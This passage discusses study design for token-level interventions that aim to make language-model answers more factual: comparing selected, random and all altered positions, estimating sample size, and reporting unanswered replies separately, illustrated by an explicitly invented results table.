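Li and colleagues therefore trained a system to predict the gain from advice at each step, and to give advice only when the predicted gain was high enough. It beat the unmodified agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. An agent's step is a whole action, so these results don't carry over to tokens in a factual reply, but the method might. A researcher could intervene at each token of many training replies, measure how often the final answer becomes correct, and train the selector on those gains instead of on labels for wrong tokens.

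### Comparing selected, random and all positions

To show that intervening only at factual tokens is better, a study should run the same intervention on the same questions in four conditions: at no positions, at the selected positions, at an equal number of random positions (drawn several times), and at all positions. A second random group of only names and numbers would show whether the detector does better than a simple rule. The study should also tune the strength separately for each condition, using other questions, because Eshraghi and colleagues found that the best strength rises when they steer fewer positions.

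Confirming a small gain takes many questions. In Sun's test, 160 of the 817 answers changed, 72 from wrong to right and 88 from right to wrong. If a similar share changes in another study, detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy between two conditions with 80% power takes about 3,800 questions.

Any comparison between tokens, including this one, should report replies without an answer separately. The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions. The middle two rows are for replies with three positions altered in each.

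| Altered positions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct among replies with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 100 | 56% |
| Three selected | 560 | 340 | 100 | 62% |
| Three random | 510 | 390 | 100 | 57% |
| All | 520 | 130 | 350 | 80% |

Altering every position gives only 20 more correct answers than no intervention and leaves 250 more questions unanswered, although it has by far the best result in the last column. Altering the selected positions gives 60 more correct answers than no intervention and 50 more than altering random positions. Only the gain of 50 over random positions is evidence that the selector found the right tokens.
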